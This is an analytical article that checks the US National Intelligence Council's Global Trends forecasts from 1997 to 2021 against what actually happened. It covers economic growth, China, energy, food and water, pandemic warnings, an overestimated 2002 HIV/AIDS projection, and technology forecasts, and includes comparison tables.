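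Several other judgements in the 2000 edition depended on strong growth and proved wrong when growth fell short. The NIC expected Western Europe to narrow the gap in economic performance with the United States, but euro-area output took until 2015 to regain its pre-crisis level, about four years longer than US output took. The NIC also expected international capital flows to remain plentiful, but in 2015 they were less than half their 2007 peak.

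Judgements that share an assumption can all fail together, which makes them riskier than they look. Suppose a report makes ten claims, each with an 80 percent chance of being right. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten million. If they all depend entirely on one assumption that has an 80 percent chance of holding, that chance is one in five. A reader may be reassured that the ten claims are consistent, even though they all depend on the same assumption.

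The crisis made the 2000 edition's growth figures look too high, but it made the 2008 edition look too cautious about China's rise to second-largest economy. Japan's economy shrank by more than 5 percent in 2009, and China overtook it in 2010.

The 2008 edition appeared in November, two months after Lehman failed. The National Intelligence Council still listed among its relative certainties that continued growth would put pressure on energy, food and water. This was sound, since growth resumed in 2010 and extrapolating from the worst months of the crash would have produced a badly wrong forecast. In 2012 the Council correctly judged that growth was unlikely to return to its pre-2008 rates for at least a decade. Measured at purchasing power parity, world growth averaged about 3 percent over the next ten years, compared with over 5 percent from 2004 to 2007.

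### China, the West and the middle class

In its 2012 summary, the NIC said that China would probably have the largest economy a few years before 2030, but it didn't say how it measured size. At purchasing power parity, China had already passed the United States by about 2017. At market exchange rates, China's economy was about 63 percent as large as the American one in 2025, down from about 76 percent in 2021. To overtake the United States by 2028, China would have to outgrow it by about 17 percent a year in dollar terms.

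The NIC could draw on the University of Denver's model, but its date for China's economy overtaking the American one was close to what a straight-line extrapolation would have given. China's economy rose from 12 percent of the size of the American one in 2000 to 52 percent in 2012, and a straight line through those two points reaches 100 percent in 2026.

The NIC anticipated China's slowdown. Citing private forecasters, it wrote that growth would probably fall from an average of 10 percent to 5 percent by 2020. China's official growth averaged about 5 percent from 2020 to 2025. Although the growth forecast was good, China's economy did not overtake the US economy at market exchange rates by the forecast date, partly because the dollar strengthened and prices rose faster in the United States than in China.

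American strength also slowed the shift of world income away from the rich countries. The NIC expected the combined share of the United States, Europe and Japan to fall from 56 percent to well under half by 2030. In 2025 it was still about 51 percent.

The NIC also expected income per person in China to pass $15,000 at PPP within about five years, and income did pass that level roughly on time. The NIC noted that this level is often a trigger for democratisation, but China has not democratised, and in 2018 it abolished the limit on its president's terms.

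The NIC's figures for the world's middle class cannot be checked because it had no consistent definition. In 2000 it wrote of a growing middle class "now 2 billion strong". In 2012 it started from about one billion and expected the number to double or triple by 2030, according to the Wilson Center's *Demographic & Environmental Dynamics Shape 'Global Trends 2030' Scenarios*.

### Energy

The NIC was wrong to be confident about energy in its 2000 projections of natural resources. Energy demand depends on how fast economies grow and which fuels they use, and neither is settled 15 years ahead.

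The NIC expected world energy demand to rise by nearly 50 percent between 2000 and 2015, but it rose by about 37 percent. It expected oil demand to reach more than 100 million barrels a day, but demand reached about 95 million. The largest error was for natural gas. The NIC expected its use to more than double, growing faster than that of any other source of energy. Gas use rose by about 45 percent, while coal use rose by about 60 percent, mostly because of China.

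The NIC had made a larger error about oil in 1997. It wrote that by 2010 the world would need extra production on the order of what OPEC was then producing, roughly 28 million barrels a day. Demand rose by about half that amount.

In 2000, the NIC also wrongly expected that meeting demand would not substantially raise real energy prices. Oil rose from under $30 a barrel to more than $100 in 2008 and again from 2011 to 2014. But the NIC correctly predicted that prices would become less stable, with periodic spikes followed by collapses. It also expected Asia to take three-quarters of Persian Gulf oil by 2015, which was about right.

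The 2012 edition's best energy forecast was that the United States could become energy independent. Thanks largely to shale drilling, the country became a net energy exporter in 2019, for the first time since 1952. It still imports a good deal of crude oil, so it is independent only in net terms.

The NIC's warning of an oil-price collapse can't be checked, because it applied only if spare production capacity exceeded 8 million barrels a day, and actual spare capacity was far lower. Prices did fall, from about $115 a barrel in June 2014 to under $30 in January 2016. Shale output had risen, and Saudi Arabia chose not to cut production to support the price. The fall badly hurt exporters such as Venezuela, so a finance minister in an oil-exporting country would still have done well to prepare for a collapse.

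### Food and water

In 2012 the NIC projected that by 2030 demand would rise by about 35 percent for food, 40 percent for water and 50 percent for energy. Demand for food seems to be on course. World cereal use, a rough measure of it, rose by about a quarter between 2012 and 2025.

Energy use rose by about a sixth between 2012 and 2024, and at that rate it would be up about 25 percent by 2030. The NIC's forecast of 50 percent roughly extended the growth rate from 2000 to 2012, when China was industrialising at its fastest.

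Data on water use are poor, but the UN estimates that it grows by about 1 percent a year, or roughly 20 percent over the period. The NIC's 40 percent resembles a well-known 2009 estimate by the 2030 Water Resources Group that demand in 2030 would exceed reliable supply by 40 percent. If the NIC relied on that estimate, it mistook a projected shortfall in supply for a projected increase in demand.

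### The projections beside a simple extrapolation

The simple forecast extends the trend of roughly the previous decade for most rows, but assumes no change for South Africa and Russia. For projections of growth over several years, the error is based on the projected and actual levels at the end of the period.

| Edition | Projection | Outcome or latest figure | Error | Simple forecast (error) | Grade |
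|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | World population over 7 billion in 2010 | 7.02 billion | 0% | 6.8 billion (−3%) | Correct |
| 2000 | World population 7.2 billion in 2015 | 7.47 billion | −4% | 7.3 billion (−2%) | Correct |
| 2012 | World population 8.3 billion in 2030 | 8.57 billion (UN projection) | −3% | 8.54 billion (0%) | Correct so far |
| 1997 | Half the world urban in 2010 | 52% | −4% | 51% (−2%) | Correct |
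| 2012 | Nearly 60% urban in 2030 | 60% (UN projection) | 0% | 61% (+2%) | Correct so far |
| 2000 | Over 400 million people in megacities in 2015 | 453 million (2014) | −12% | Not calculated | Correct |
| 2000 | South Africa's population 38.7 million in 2015 | 55 million | −30% | 43.4 million (−21%) | Wrong |
| 2000 | Russia's population as low as 130–135 million in 2015 | 144 million | −8% | 146 million (+1%) | Right direction, wrong size |
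| 1997 | Income per person up over 2% a year to 2010 | 1.8% at market rates | +3% | 1.4% (−5%) | Correct |
| 2000 | World growth back to about 5% a year | 3% | +33% | 2.9% (−1%) | Wrong |
| 2012 | China growing 5% a year by 2020 | 5% (2020–25 average) | 0% | 10% (+100%) | Correct |
| 2012 | China passes the US before 2030, implying 94% of US size in 2025 | 63% at market rates | +49% | 97% (+54%) | Right direction, wrong speed so far |
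| 1997 | Oil demand up by OPEC's output, to about 102 million barrels a day in 2010 | 88 million | +16% | 88 million (0%) | Right direction, wrong size |
| 2000 | Energy demand up nearly 50% by 2015 | Up 37% | +9% | Up 24% (−9%) | Right direction, wrong size |
| 2000 | Oil demand over 100 million barrels a day in 2015 | 95 million | +5% | 90 million (−5%) | Right direction, wrong size |
| 2000 | Gas use up over 100% by 2015 | Up 45% | +38% | Up 36% (−6%) | Right direction, wrong size |
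| 2012 | US energy independence by 2030 | Net exporter from 2019 | No figure given | Net exporter from about 2021 | Correct |
| 2012 | Oil-price collapse if spare capacity exceeds 8 million barrels | Collapse in 2014–16, condition unmet | No figure given | Not calculated | Not checkable |
| 2012 | Food demand up 35% by 2030 | On course for about 35% | 0% | Up 34% (−1%) | Correct so far |
| 2012 | Water demand up 40% by 2030 | On course for about 20% | +17% | Up 20% (0%) | Right direction, wrong size so far |
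| 2012 | Energy demand up 50% by 2030 | On course for about 25% | +20% | Up 53% (+22%) | Right direction, wrong size so far |

The simple forecast had the smaller error in nine of the 18 rows that allow a comparison, the NIC in seven, and they tied in two. The two errors differ by more than 5 percentage points in only seven rows, and the simple forecast was closer in all of those except China's slowdown. This fits Philip Tetlock's finding, reported by The Washington Times, that political analysts were less accurate than simple extrapolation.

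The accuracy of extrapolation, however, depends on the period chosen. The average for the 1990s gave an excellent forecast of world growth, but the boom at the end of that decade gave a poor one. China boomed from 2000 to 2012, so extending the trends from those years to 2030 produces nearly the same errors the NIC made about energy demand and about when China would overtake the United States.

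## Did the reports predict the COVID-19 pandemic?

The NIC several times described a pandemic much like COVID-19, but it never predicted that one would happen. In each edition from 2004 to 2017, it wrote about a new disease that could do worldwide damage but gave no probability. Its fullest description, in 2008, was good on how such a disease would spread, but its worst case was more than ten times deadlier than COVID-19. A separate NIC forecast from 2002, on AIDS in five large countries, was at least six times too high.

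### What the editions said about disease

*How the Intelligence Community Predicted COVID-19*, a review of the series published by The Dispatch in the first months of the outbreak, says the 1997 edition did not mention the possibility of a pandemic, so the edition's grade here is "not mentioned". Swine flu spread around the world in 2009, a year before the edition's target year, and may have killed up to 500,000 people.

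In 2000 the National Intelligence Council (NIC) was mainly concerned with diseases that already existed. It expected AIDS to be a major problem in Africa, India, Southeast Asia and parts of the former Soviet Union, and possibly in China. It correctly expected noninfectious diseases to be the greater challenge in rich countries. John Gannon, the NIC's chairman, repeated the health forecasts in a speech the following March, saying that tuberculosis, malaria, hepatitis and particularly AIDS would "continue to increase rapidly", and that AIDS and tuberculosis together would probably cause most deaths in most developing countries (Gannon 2001). This was badly wrong, as the two diseases caused about 2.5 million of the world's 56 million deaths in 2015, and malaria deaths had fallen by about half since 2000. Only one sentence was about the possibility of a new epidemic "on the scale of HIV/AIDS".

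SARS, a disease caused by a new coronavirus, emerged in China in 2002 and killed almost 10 percent of the people who caught it. The NIC wrote in its 2004 edition that some experts thought a new pandemic was "only a matter of time". It added that one could halt travel and trade for an extended period and overwhelm health services. The Dispatch called this one of the most astonishingly accurate predictions in the history of US intelligence, largely because the edition's target year was 2020.

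The match in dates was a coincidence, since the NIC had not written that a pandemic would come in or by 2020. Code and Dagger's *When US Intel Predicted a Future 2020, 'Pandemic' Got Short Rift* also points out that the edition discusses pandemics in only one short section, on what could derail globalisation. The passage is not checkable because it says "could" and relies on unnamed experts. Its description of a pandemic's effects was about half right. International tourist arrivals fell by more than 70 percent in 2020, but goods trade fell by only about 5 percent and passed its earlier level the next year.

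In 2012 the National Intelligence Council put a severe pandemic on its list of eight black swans. It wrote that nobody could predict which pathogen would start spreading next, or when or where. But it warned that an easily transmissible respiratory disease that "kills or incapacitates more than one percent of its victims" could cause millions of people to suffer and die around the world in less than six months. COVID-19 came close to this description. Six months after China reported the first cluster of cases, countries had confirmed about 10 million infections and 500,000 deaths.

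The same edition's Stalled Engines scenario included a pandemic. In that scenario, rich countries cut themselves off from poorer ones, and globalisation stalls but survives. A fictional analyst writing in 2030 says that border controls helped the United States, some Europeans and even China cope with the disease better than the developing world did. In the COVID-19 pandemic, however, the United States had one of the highest death rates of any rich country.

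The National Intelligence Council's 2017 report, *Global Trends: Paradox of Progress*, came closest to dating the pandemic. Its "Islands" scenario describes a "global pandemic of 2023" that sharply reduces travel, slows trade and lowers productivity. The date was three years late, which would be impressive for a forecast, but the council chose it for a story and gave the scenario no probability. The report's main text claimed only, and correctly, that more travel and poor health systems would make infectious diseases harder to manage.

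### The 2008 description beside COVID-19

In 2008 the NIC gave a full page to what would follow "if a pandemic disease emerges by 2025". Intel Today's *Coronavirus* (2020), a blog post that reprinted the text that March, wrongly told readers that the NIC had warned world leaders a pandemic would hit before 2025. Because one did emerge, readers can check the page's details against what happened.

| What the NIC wrote in 2008 | What happened with COVID-19 | Grade |
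|---|---|---|
| A new, highly transmissible respiratory illness | It was one | Correct |
| Bird flu such as H5N1 a likely cause; SARS coronavirus and other flu strains also possible | A coronavirus closely related to SARS | Wrong on the main candidate |
| Probably starts somewhere like China or Southeast Asia | First known cases in Wuhan, China | Correct |
| Weak health monitoring and a slow response delay recognition | Recognition was late, but partly because officials withheld information | Correct |
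| Travellers with mild or no symptoms carry it abroad despite travel limits | They did | Correct |
| New waves every few months | Several waves a year at first | Correct |
| No effective vaccine | None until December 2020 | Correct at first |
| More tension and conflict within and between countries | Border closures, export bans and protests, but no war over the disease | Right direction, wrong size |
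| Worst case: a third of the world ill, hundreds of millions dead | About 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020–21 | Not checkable |

The last figure comes from the World Health Organization (WHO). Excess deaths are those above the number expected in normal years, so they include people who died of COVID-19 without being tested and people who died because hospitals were full. The NIC's toll cannot be checked because the NIC presented it as a worst case. It was also less extreme than it looks, since the influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million of the world's 1.8 billion people, and the same share of the 2008 population would have been about 190 million.

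Still, an official who planned around the NIC's worst case would have prepared for a different disease. In that scenario, a third of the world falls ill and 200 million people die, so the disease kills about 9 percent of those who fall ill, roughly the rate for SARS. COVID-19 spread further and was much less deadly. By late 2021 it had probably infected more than 40 percent of the world's population and had killed fewer than one in 200 of those infected. That combination created a political problem the NIC had not described. Many people saw that they would almost certainly survive the disease, so they objected to lockdowns and masks.

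The choice of main candidate also mattered, because American planners had concentrated on influenza and stockpiled antiviral drugs that do not work against coronaviruses. It is hard to blame the NIC much for this choice, since most specialists were worried about H5N1 at the time. But it also deserves little credit for including the right pathogen, because its list of bird flu, SARS and "other influenza strains" covered nearly every respiratory pathogen that anyone then thought could cause a pandemic.

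The NIC did better at predicting how a pandemic would spread. SARS patients were mostly infectious when they were visibly ill, which is largely why health workers could contain the outbreak. By mentioning travellers without symptoms, the NIC gave officials a reason to doubt that screening passengers for fever would keep a pandemic out. Its account of the delay was less useful, because it blamed poor monitoring in the country of origin, and better laboratories would have done little to shorten the delay in China. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January 2020, but the authorities reprimanded doctors who raised the alarm and did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people.

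Admirers of the 2008 page have tended to leave out its weaker parts. *APARC Fellow Thomas Fingar on the U.S. Intelligence Report* (2020), published by Stanford's Shorenstein APARC, calls the scenario "woefully accurate", but the passage it quotes omits both H5N1 and the death toll. Fingar, a former NIC chairman who now works at APARC, was more careful. He said the page was not a prediction but an attempt to make policymakers think beyond the end of their administration.

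Swine flu tested the forecast before COVID-19 did. It appeared about five months after the NIC published the edition. It was a new strain of influenza, but not H5N1. Doctors first identified it in Mexico and California, not in Asia, and it was far milder than the worst case. The NIC was therefore right about where a pandemic would start for one of the two pandemics.

### How much credit does naming the hazard earn?

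Anyone with a list of past pandemics could have identified the risk of another. Four influenza pandemics occurred in about a century, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, or 0.04 a year. If pandemics arrive independently at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−rate × *t*). Over 15 years, that chance is 1 − e^(−0.04 × 15), or about 45 percent. For a pandemic on the scale of 1918, which happened once in that century, it is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 15), or about 14 percent.

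These figures are rough because four pandemics are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the true average were one a century, the chance of a pandemic in 15 years would be 14 percent, and if it were ten a century, 78 percent. In 2004 the NIC's analysts could count only three pandemics, which lowers the estimate from 45 percent to about 36 percent. Even so, the chance of a new pandemic within the period covered by any one edition was close to even, and the NIC could have published that estimate. A finance ministry can weigh a 45 percent chance against the cost of a stockpile much more easily than it can weigh "only a matter of time".

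The UK Health Security Agency has since published such a figure, putting the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic in the next five years at more than 25 percent, according to Le Net (2026), in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*. Adding COVID-19 to the past century's record as a fifth pandemic gives about 22 percent, so the agency seems to think the risk has risen somewhat.

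The Dispatch concedes that one can find an intelligence warning about almost anything, but argues that the agencies rarely repeat a warning year after year, as they did for pandemics. The repetition shows that pandemics were not an afterthought, but it is weaker evidence of foresight because many of the warnings followed outbreaks. The NIC wrote its 2004 passage after SARS, its 2008 page after several years of alarm about bird flu, and its 2017 edition after Ebola and Zika.

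The intelligence agencies' yearly threat assessments to Congress gave more useful warnings, because they named problems a government could fix. In 2010 the Director of National Intelligence pointed to gaps in disease surveillance and American dependence on foreign suppliers for many critical drugs. In 2011 the Director recommended stockpiling medical supplies. Yet by early 2020 the government still had not replaced most of the protective masks it had distributed from the national stockpile during the swine flu pandemic. Officials who received the warning and did not act on it were therefore partly responsible for the failure in 2020.

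### The AIDS forecast that was far too high

To judge how well the NIC warns about disease, one also has to count its false alarms. In September 2002 it published an assessment of HIV/AIDS in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Russia, India and China. The assessment was separate from the *Global Trends* series, but the NIC produced it in a similar way, with a conference of officials and outside experts. David Gordon, a main author of the 2000 *Global Trends* report, oversaw it, and the reviewers included the well-known AIDS researchers Anthony Fauci and Robert Gallo.

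The National Intelligence Council's *The Next Wave of HIV/AIDS* (2002) projected that the number of infected people in the five countries would rise from 14–23 million to 50–75 million by 2010. The table compares the projections with estimates for 2009. The estimate for Nigeria comes from the *2010 Global Report* (2010) by UNAIDS, the UN programme on HIV/AIDS, and those for India and Russia come from VOA's *Countries with Largest Number of People Living with HIV Infections*.

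| Country | NIC's estimate for 2002 (millions) | NIC's projection for 2010 (millions) | Estimate for 2009 (millions) | Projection too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 4–6 | 10–15 | 3.3 | 3–5 times |
| Ethiopia | 3–5 | 7–10 | about 1 at most | at least 7 times |
| Russia | 1–2 | 5–8 | 0.98 | 5–8 times |
| India | 5–8 | 20–25 | 2.4 | 8–10 times |
| China | 1–2 | 10–15 | 0.74 | 14–20 times |
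| Total | 14–23 | 50–75 | about 8.4 | 6–9 times |

UNAIDS gave no figure for Ethiopia, so that row uses later estimates. The Chinese figure is the official one for 2009. It is consistent with a summary carried by NATAP, an American AIDS information service, which put the total for all of Asia at 4.7 million in 2008, about half of it in India.

The forecast was far too high. UNAIDS estimated that 33.3 million people worldwide were living with HIV in 2009, so even the low end of the NIC's projection for five countries was 50 percent above the world total. According to aidsmap's *60 million Africans with HIV by 2007, says US intelligence group*, the NIC also thought that more than 60 million Africans could have the virus by 2007. In 2009, sub-Saharan Africa had 22.5 million people with HIV.

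### Did treatment and prevention make the difference?

There is some evidence that governments heeded the warning, which could explain part of the gap between forecast and outcome. In October 2002 American agencies described new activity in response to the assessment (Porter, 2002, *U.S. Officials Plot Strategy to Confront Second Wave of HIV/AIDS*). President George W. Bush had read it, according to Washington File (2004), a State Department news service. In January 2003 he announced a $15 billion programme against AIDS abroad. The programme has saved millions of lives, but it cannot account for most of the gap.

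Much of the error was in the NIC's starting figures. The NIC knew that governments often understated infections, so it raised the official figures using the views of academics and aid groups. For India, it went from 4 million to 5–8 million. Indians met the NIC's forecast with anger and derision, amfAR's *Asia and the Pacific* (2003) reported, and they were right about the numbers, because even the official figure was too high. That figure relied heavily on tests of pregnant women at clinics, which the NIC had called the most reliable indicator. When a survey tested a sample of the general population, the estimate fell from 5.7 million to 2.5 million. UNAIDS's *2.5 million people living with HIV in India* (2007) explains that experts also revised the figures for earlier years, back to 2002.

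For Nigeria, about half of the NIC's error came from overestimating how many people were already infected, a mistake that no later policy could have caused. The midpoint of its projection, 12.5 million, was 3.8 times the 2009 figure. The NIC started from an estimate of about 5 million, which was 1.9 times the 2.7 million that UNAIDS later estimated for 2001. It then expected the number infected to grow 2.5-fold, but it grew only about 1.2-fold, which doubled the overestimate.

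Treatment explains even less. It keeps infected people alive, so it tends to increase the number living with HIV. It also makes them less likely to infect others, but it arrived too late to have much effect by 2010. Only a few hundred thousand people in poorer countries were receiving antiretroviral drugs in 2002, compared with 6.6 million at the end of 2010, according to UNAIDS (2011). The NIC was too pessimistic about this expansion. It noted that the price of a year's drugs had dropped from about $10,000 to as little as $500, but still thought the total cost would be too high for large, poor countries. Prices continued to fall, and foreign donors paid much of the cost.

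Prevention probably helped more. UNAIDS's *Global Report 2010* (2010) counted 2.6 million new infections worldwide in 2009, down from 3.1 million in 1999. But for the NIC's projection to come true, there had to be far more infections than were occurring. Even a rise from 23 million, the top of its 2002 range, to 50 million, the bottom of its 2010 range, meant adding 27 million people in eight years. That is 3.4 million a year in five countries, plus enough new infections to offset deaths. This seemed less implausible in 2002, because UNAIDS then believed that about 5 million people were catching the virus each year.

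The pattern across countries also counts against the defence. Bush's programme concentrated on 15 countries, including Nigeria and Ethiopia but not Russia, India or China. If American money had been the main reason for the gap, the NIC's forecasts should have been most accurate for countries outside the programme. Instead, its errors for India and China were much larger than its error for Nigeria. India and China expanded their own AIDS programmes, so prevention may have played a part there. In Russia the response was weaker and infections rose. AVERT's *Global HIV and AIDS estimates, 2009 and 2010* says the number of people with HIV more than tripled in Eastern Europe and Central Asia after 2000. The NIC's figure for Russia was still at least five times too high.

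The AIDS forecast therefore cannot be excused on the grounds that it led people to prevent what it predicted, although it may have done good by helping to win support for treatment. False alarms can also do harm. The National Intelligence Council noted that attention to AIDS could draw money away from tuberculosis and malaria.

### How the 2021 edition treated COVID-19

The NIC published its seventh edition in March 2021, when vaccination had just begun, and called the pandemic the greatest global disruption since the Second World War. In a passage quoted by Code and Dagger, it wrote that previous editions had imagined a pandemic but "lacked a full picture of the breadth and depth of its disruptive potential". That is a fair criticism of how those editions treated daily life and politics, but the pandemic imagined in the 2008 edition killed many more people than COVID-19.

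The NIC mostly expected COVID-19 to speed up changes that had already begun. It thought the pandemic would leave governments with more debt, encourage companies to spread their supply chains over more countries, deepen inequality and expose weak international cooperation. The debt forecast has held so far. Public debt remains well above its 2019 level as a share of the world economy, and Sri Lanka and Ghana both defaulted in 2022. Supply chains have moved in the expected direction, but American tariffs on China probably contributed at least as much as the virus. Tourist arrivals had returned to about their 2019 level by 2024.

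The record on cooperation is mixed, since WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but the United States left the organisation in January 2026. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank set up, found that "the trajectory of pandemic risk is moving in the wrong direction", according to The Week's *Is the world becoming more vulnerable to future pandemics?* (2026). It concluded this even though governments now have far more knowledge and better tools than before COVID-19. American intelligence agencies had similarly judged in ODNI's *National Intelligence Estimate* (2023) that climate and social changes would "almost certainly" raise the risk of major health emergencies over the next decade. Like the NIC's earlier warnings, this judgement gave a probability for a rise in risk, not for a pandemic, so neither one outbreak nor ten years without one would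 settle whether it was right.

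## How well did the reports foresee technology, including artificial intelligence?

The NIC and its contractors named many technologies that later mattered, but they often misjudged how fast each would spread. They expected too much from longevity medicine, biofuels and internet-connected objects, and too little from solar panels and batteries. They gave artificial intelligence (AI) little attention before 2017. In 2021 the NIC listed "runaway AI" among threats to life on a global scale, but it did not say how such a disaster might happen or when machines might match human intelligence.

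Many of the firmest claims are in studies that the NIC commissioned from outside researchers. These studies had more room for technical detail than the reports did.

### RAND's picture of 2015

For the 2000 edition, the NIC paid the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to survey biotechnology, new materials and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). In *The Global Technology Revolution*, Anton, Silberglitt and Schneider (2001) presented the result as foresight rather than a forecast, and warned that many of the outlooks they drew on were optimistic. They still made several checkable claims.

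The three researchers' best forecast was about computer chips. They expected the gate of a transistor, the part that switches the current on and off, to shrink to between 20 and 35 nanometres by 2015. The most advanced chips on sale that year had gates of roughly 20 to 25 nanometres. This was easier to forecast than most things because the chip industry published a roadmap of its targets. The researchers also rightly doubted that quantum or molecular computers would have much effect by 2015.

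They did worse on medicine. They thought custom drugs, gene therapy, bionic implants and other advances would probably bring a "marked acceleration" in human life spans by 2015, with rich countries benefiting first. Life expectancy did rise by about five years worldwide between 2000 and 2015, which the World Health Organization called the fastest increase since the 1960s. But Americans gained only about two years. The largest gains were in Africa, where they came mostly from AIDS drugs, malaria control and better child health.

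Anton and colleagues also thought that scientists might be able to clone humans by 2015, and that rogue experimenters would probably try. They cited a company called Clonaid, which announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never offered proof. Nobody has shown that a cloned human exists. Their worry about rogue scientists came true with gene editing instead. In 2018, He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls in China using CRISPR, a cheap method that dates from 2012. RAND had described inserting, deleting and modifying genes directly, so it correctly foresaw what CRISPR would be used for before the method existed.

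Similarly, RAND foresaw clothes that would monitor vital signs and deliver medicines, but by 2015 people who wanted to track their heart rate were buying watches and wristbands.

In a second study for the NIC, RAND looked ahead to 2020 and listed cheap solar energy among 16 promising applications. The NIC was less hopeful about new energy technologies in its 2008 edition.

### Six technologies for 2025

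For that edition, the NIC hired another contractor, SRI Consulting Business Intelligence. SRI's analysts started with 102 technologies and chose the six most likely to strengthen or weaken American power by 2025. In the NIC's *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008), they wrote four scenarios for each technology by combining two uncertainties, such as how fast the science would advance and how much governments would support it. They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, so the table shows only whether events stayed within the range they covered.

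| Technology | Least and most ambitious scenarios | Situation in 2025 | Within the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing ageing | No breakthrough in people; ageing becomes treatable | Results in mice, but no approved treatment for people | Yes, near the bottom |
| Energy storage | No breakthrough, and wars over energy; cheap hydrogen powers most transport | Cheap batteries, with a plug on about a quarter of new cars | No |
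| Biofuels | 5% of US transport fuel; US demand for petroleum fuel down more than 35% | About 6% of transport fuel, and oil demand close to its 2007 level | Yes, near the bottom |
| Clean coal | Coal falls below half of US electricity; coal rises to nearly two-thirds | About a sixth | Yes, but for other reasons |
| Service robots | Niche products; robots care for the elderly and do skilled work | Robot vacuum cleaners, warehouse robots and military drones | Yes, in the middle |
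| Internet of things | Connected objects mostly in workplaces; connected objects everywhere | About 21 billion devices, many of them in homes | Yes, in the middle |

The ageing scenario that most closely matches what happened is "Animal Magic", in which treatments work in animals but not in people, while other fields of medicine produce more breakthroughs and attract more public interest. Rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice, but the great medical success of the early 2020s was a group of drugs for diabetes and obesity. American life expectancy was about 79 in 2024, barely a year more than the figure SRI gave for 2005.

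SRI's analysts saw that a breakthrough in energy storage could move the world away from fossil fuels, but they mostly favored hydrogen. In their most ambitious scenario, fuel cells power cars, trains, ships and planes. None of the four scenarios has ordinary batteries replacing petrol on a large scale. The price of battery packs fell by more than 90 percent between 2010 and 2025, while fuel-cell cars remained well under 0.1 percent of car sales.

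For each technology, SRI also gave officials a list of signposts to watch. The list for energy storage included sales of hybrids, fuel-cell cars and vehicles powered by ultracapacitors, which store and release charge very quickly. It left out sales of battery cars but included the cost of battery materials, and an official who tracked that cost would have noticed the change early.

The biofuel scenario called "Stalled" was the most accurate. SRI's analysts imagined that fuel from grasses and crop waste would stay too expensive, that drivers who cared about the environment would choose hybrid and electric cars instead, and that oil would cost $50 to $75 a barrel. All three were true in 2025. In the opposite scenario, a price spike to $100 a barrel helps push the United States into biofuels. Oil had already passed $100 by the time the study came out in April 2008, and it stayed above that level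 for long periods without causing such a shift.

In the National Intelligence Council study, SRI was suitably cautious about capturing carbon dioxide from coal plants, which it thought was "by no means certain" to succeed before 2025. Very few plants do it even now. But in the "King Coal" scenario, solar and wind together supply no more than 10 percent of American electricity in 2025, and they actually supplied more than 17 percent. SRI did include a scenario in which coal declined because of strict carbon rules and cheaper alternatives. Cheap shale gas caused much of the actual decline, and shale drilling was not one of the six technologies.

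The robot forecasts were good. SRI expected Chinese companies to compete well in household robots by 2025. In one scenario iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, sells its household business in 2015 because of Chinese competition. The real iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and agreed to a takeover by its Chinese manufacturer. SRI also expected military drones to become much more autonomous, and warned that terrorists could use cheap ones. By 2017 the Islamic State was dropping grenades from small drones. But the estimate that the market for nonindustrial robots could reach $15 billion by 2015 was about twice the real figure.

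SRI forecast the dangers of the internet of things (everyday objects connected to the internet) better than its conveniences. In its most ambitious scenario, shoppers in 2017 walk out of most stores without stopping at a till. Amazon opened a shop like that in 2018, but in 2024 it began removing the system from its larger American grocery stores. SRI warned that connected objects would become targets for malicious software. In 2016 criminals took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers with a program called Mirai and used them to knock major websites offline.

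Five of the six technologies ended up within SRI's range, but most of the ranges were easy to hit because they extended from failure to great success. The study was most useful where the analysts made a definite claim or told officials what to watch.

### The 2012 technology chapter

In 2012 the National Intelligence Council named four areas of technology that would shape the world by 2030: information, automation and manufacturing, resources, and health. It wrote that a shift in technological activity from the West to the East and South would "almost certainly" continue. It thought Asian manufacturers were poised to dominate many emerging markets in automation, as China had just done with solar panels. China has since become the largest maker of electric cars, batteries and small drones, and it installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. The shift to the South has been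 much weaker.

The resources list contains both a clear success and a likely failure. The NIC expected solar energy and advanced biofuels, among other technologies, to be at the forefront of meeting the world's needs. Solar panels produced less than half a percent of the world's electricity in 2012 and about 7 percent in 2024, while advanced biofuels remain marginal. The NIC did not say which of the two would grow faster, so the list would have given a minister little help in deciding where to spend research money. The list also included shale drilling, and that forecast held up well, though the American boom had already begun.

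In information technology, the NIC focused on large data sets, social networks and "smart cities", which use sensors and software to manage traffic, water and power. It expected new cities to have partly integrated systems by 2030, which is roughly what has happened. India's national smart cities programme had completed more than 90 percent of its about 8,000 projects by early 2025, although many were ordinary roads and pipes.

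The NIC foresaw that organisations would use far more of the data they collected, and that customers might object. Six months after the report came out, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how much data American intelligence was collecting. The NIC was less accurate when it wrote that advances in data storage and analysis pointed to "a coming economic boom" in North America. The US economy grew about 2.5 percent a year from 2013 to 2025, more slowly than in the 1990s.

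The chapter's more futuristic technologies have arrived slowly. The NIC thought self-driving cars could begin to relieve congestion and 3D printing could replace some mass production. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but nearly all cars still need a driver. 3D printing is common in making dental aligners and hearing aids, but the industry earns about $15 billion a year, around 0.1 percent of the value that manufacturers add worldwide. The NIC also expected human augmentation, such as brain implants that give people new abilities, to be available by about 2030 to those who could pay. So far, only a small number of patients have implants that let them control a computer by thought, mostly in trials for people with paralysis.

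### What came late or not at all

The NIC came close to foreseeing the smartphone. Its 2000 report described the prospect of wireless internet access everywhere, through handheld devices and large numbers of cheap low-orbit satellites. Apple released the iPhone in 2007. SpaceX began launching its Starlink internet satellites in large numbers in 2019, four years after the report's target year.

The National Intelligence Council was slower to see what social media would do to politics in rich countries. In 2012 it noted that social networks allowed both useful and dangerous communication across borders, but the problems it listed were how the companies would make money and how users would balance privacy against usefulness. Four years later, Russian operatives posed as Americans on Facebook and Twitter to influence the US presidential election.

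The reports were also late to feature gene editing and mRNA vaccines, which give cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus. Neither was a headline technology in the commissioned studies or the 2012 report, although the main CRISPR gene-editing paper appeared six months before that report. By the time the NIC praised the unprecedented speed of the COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, millions of people had already received them.

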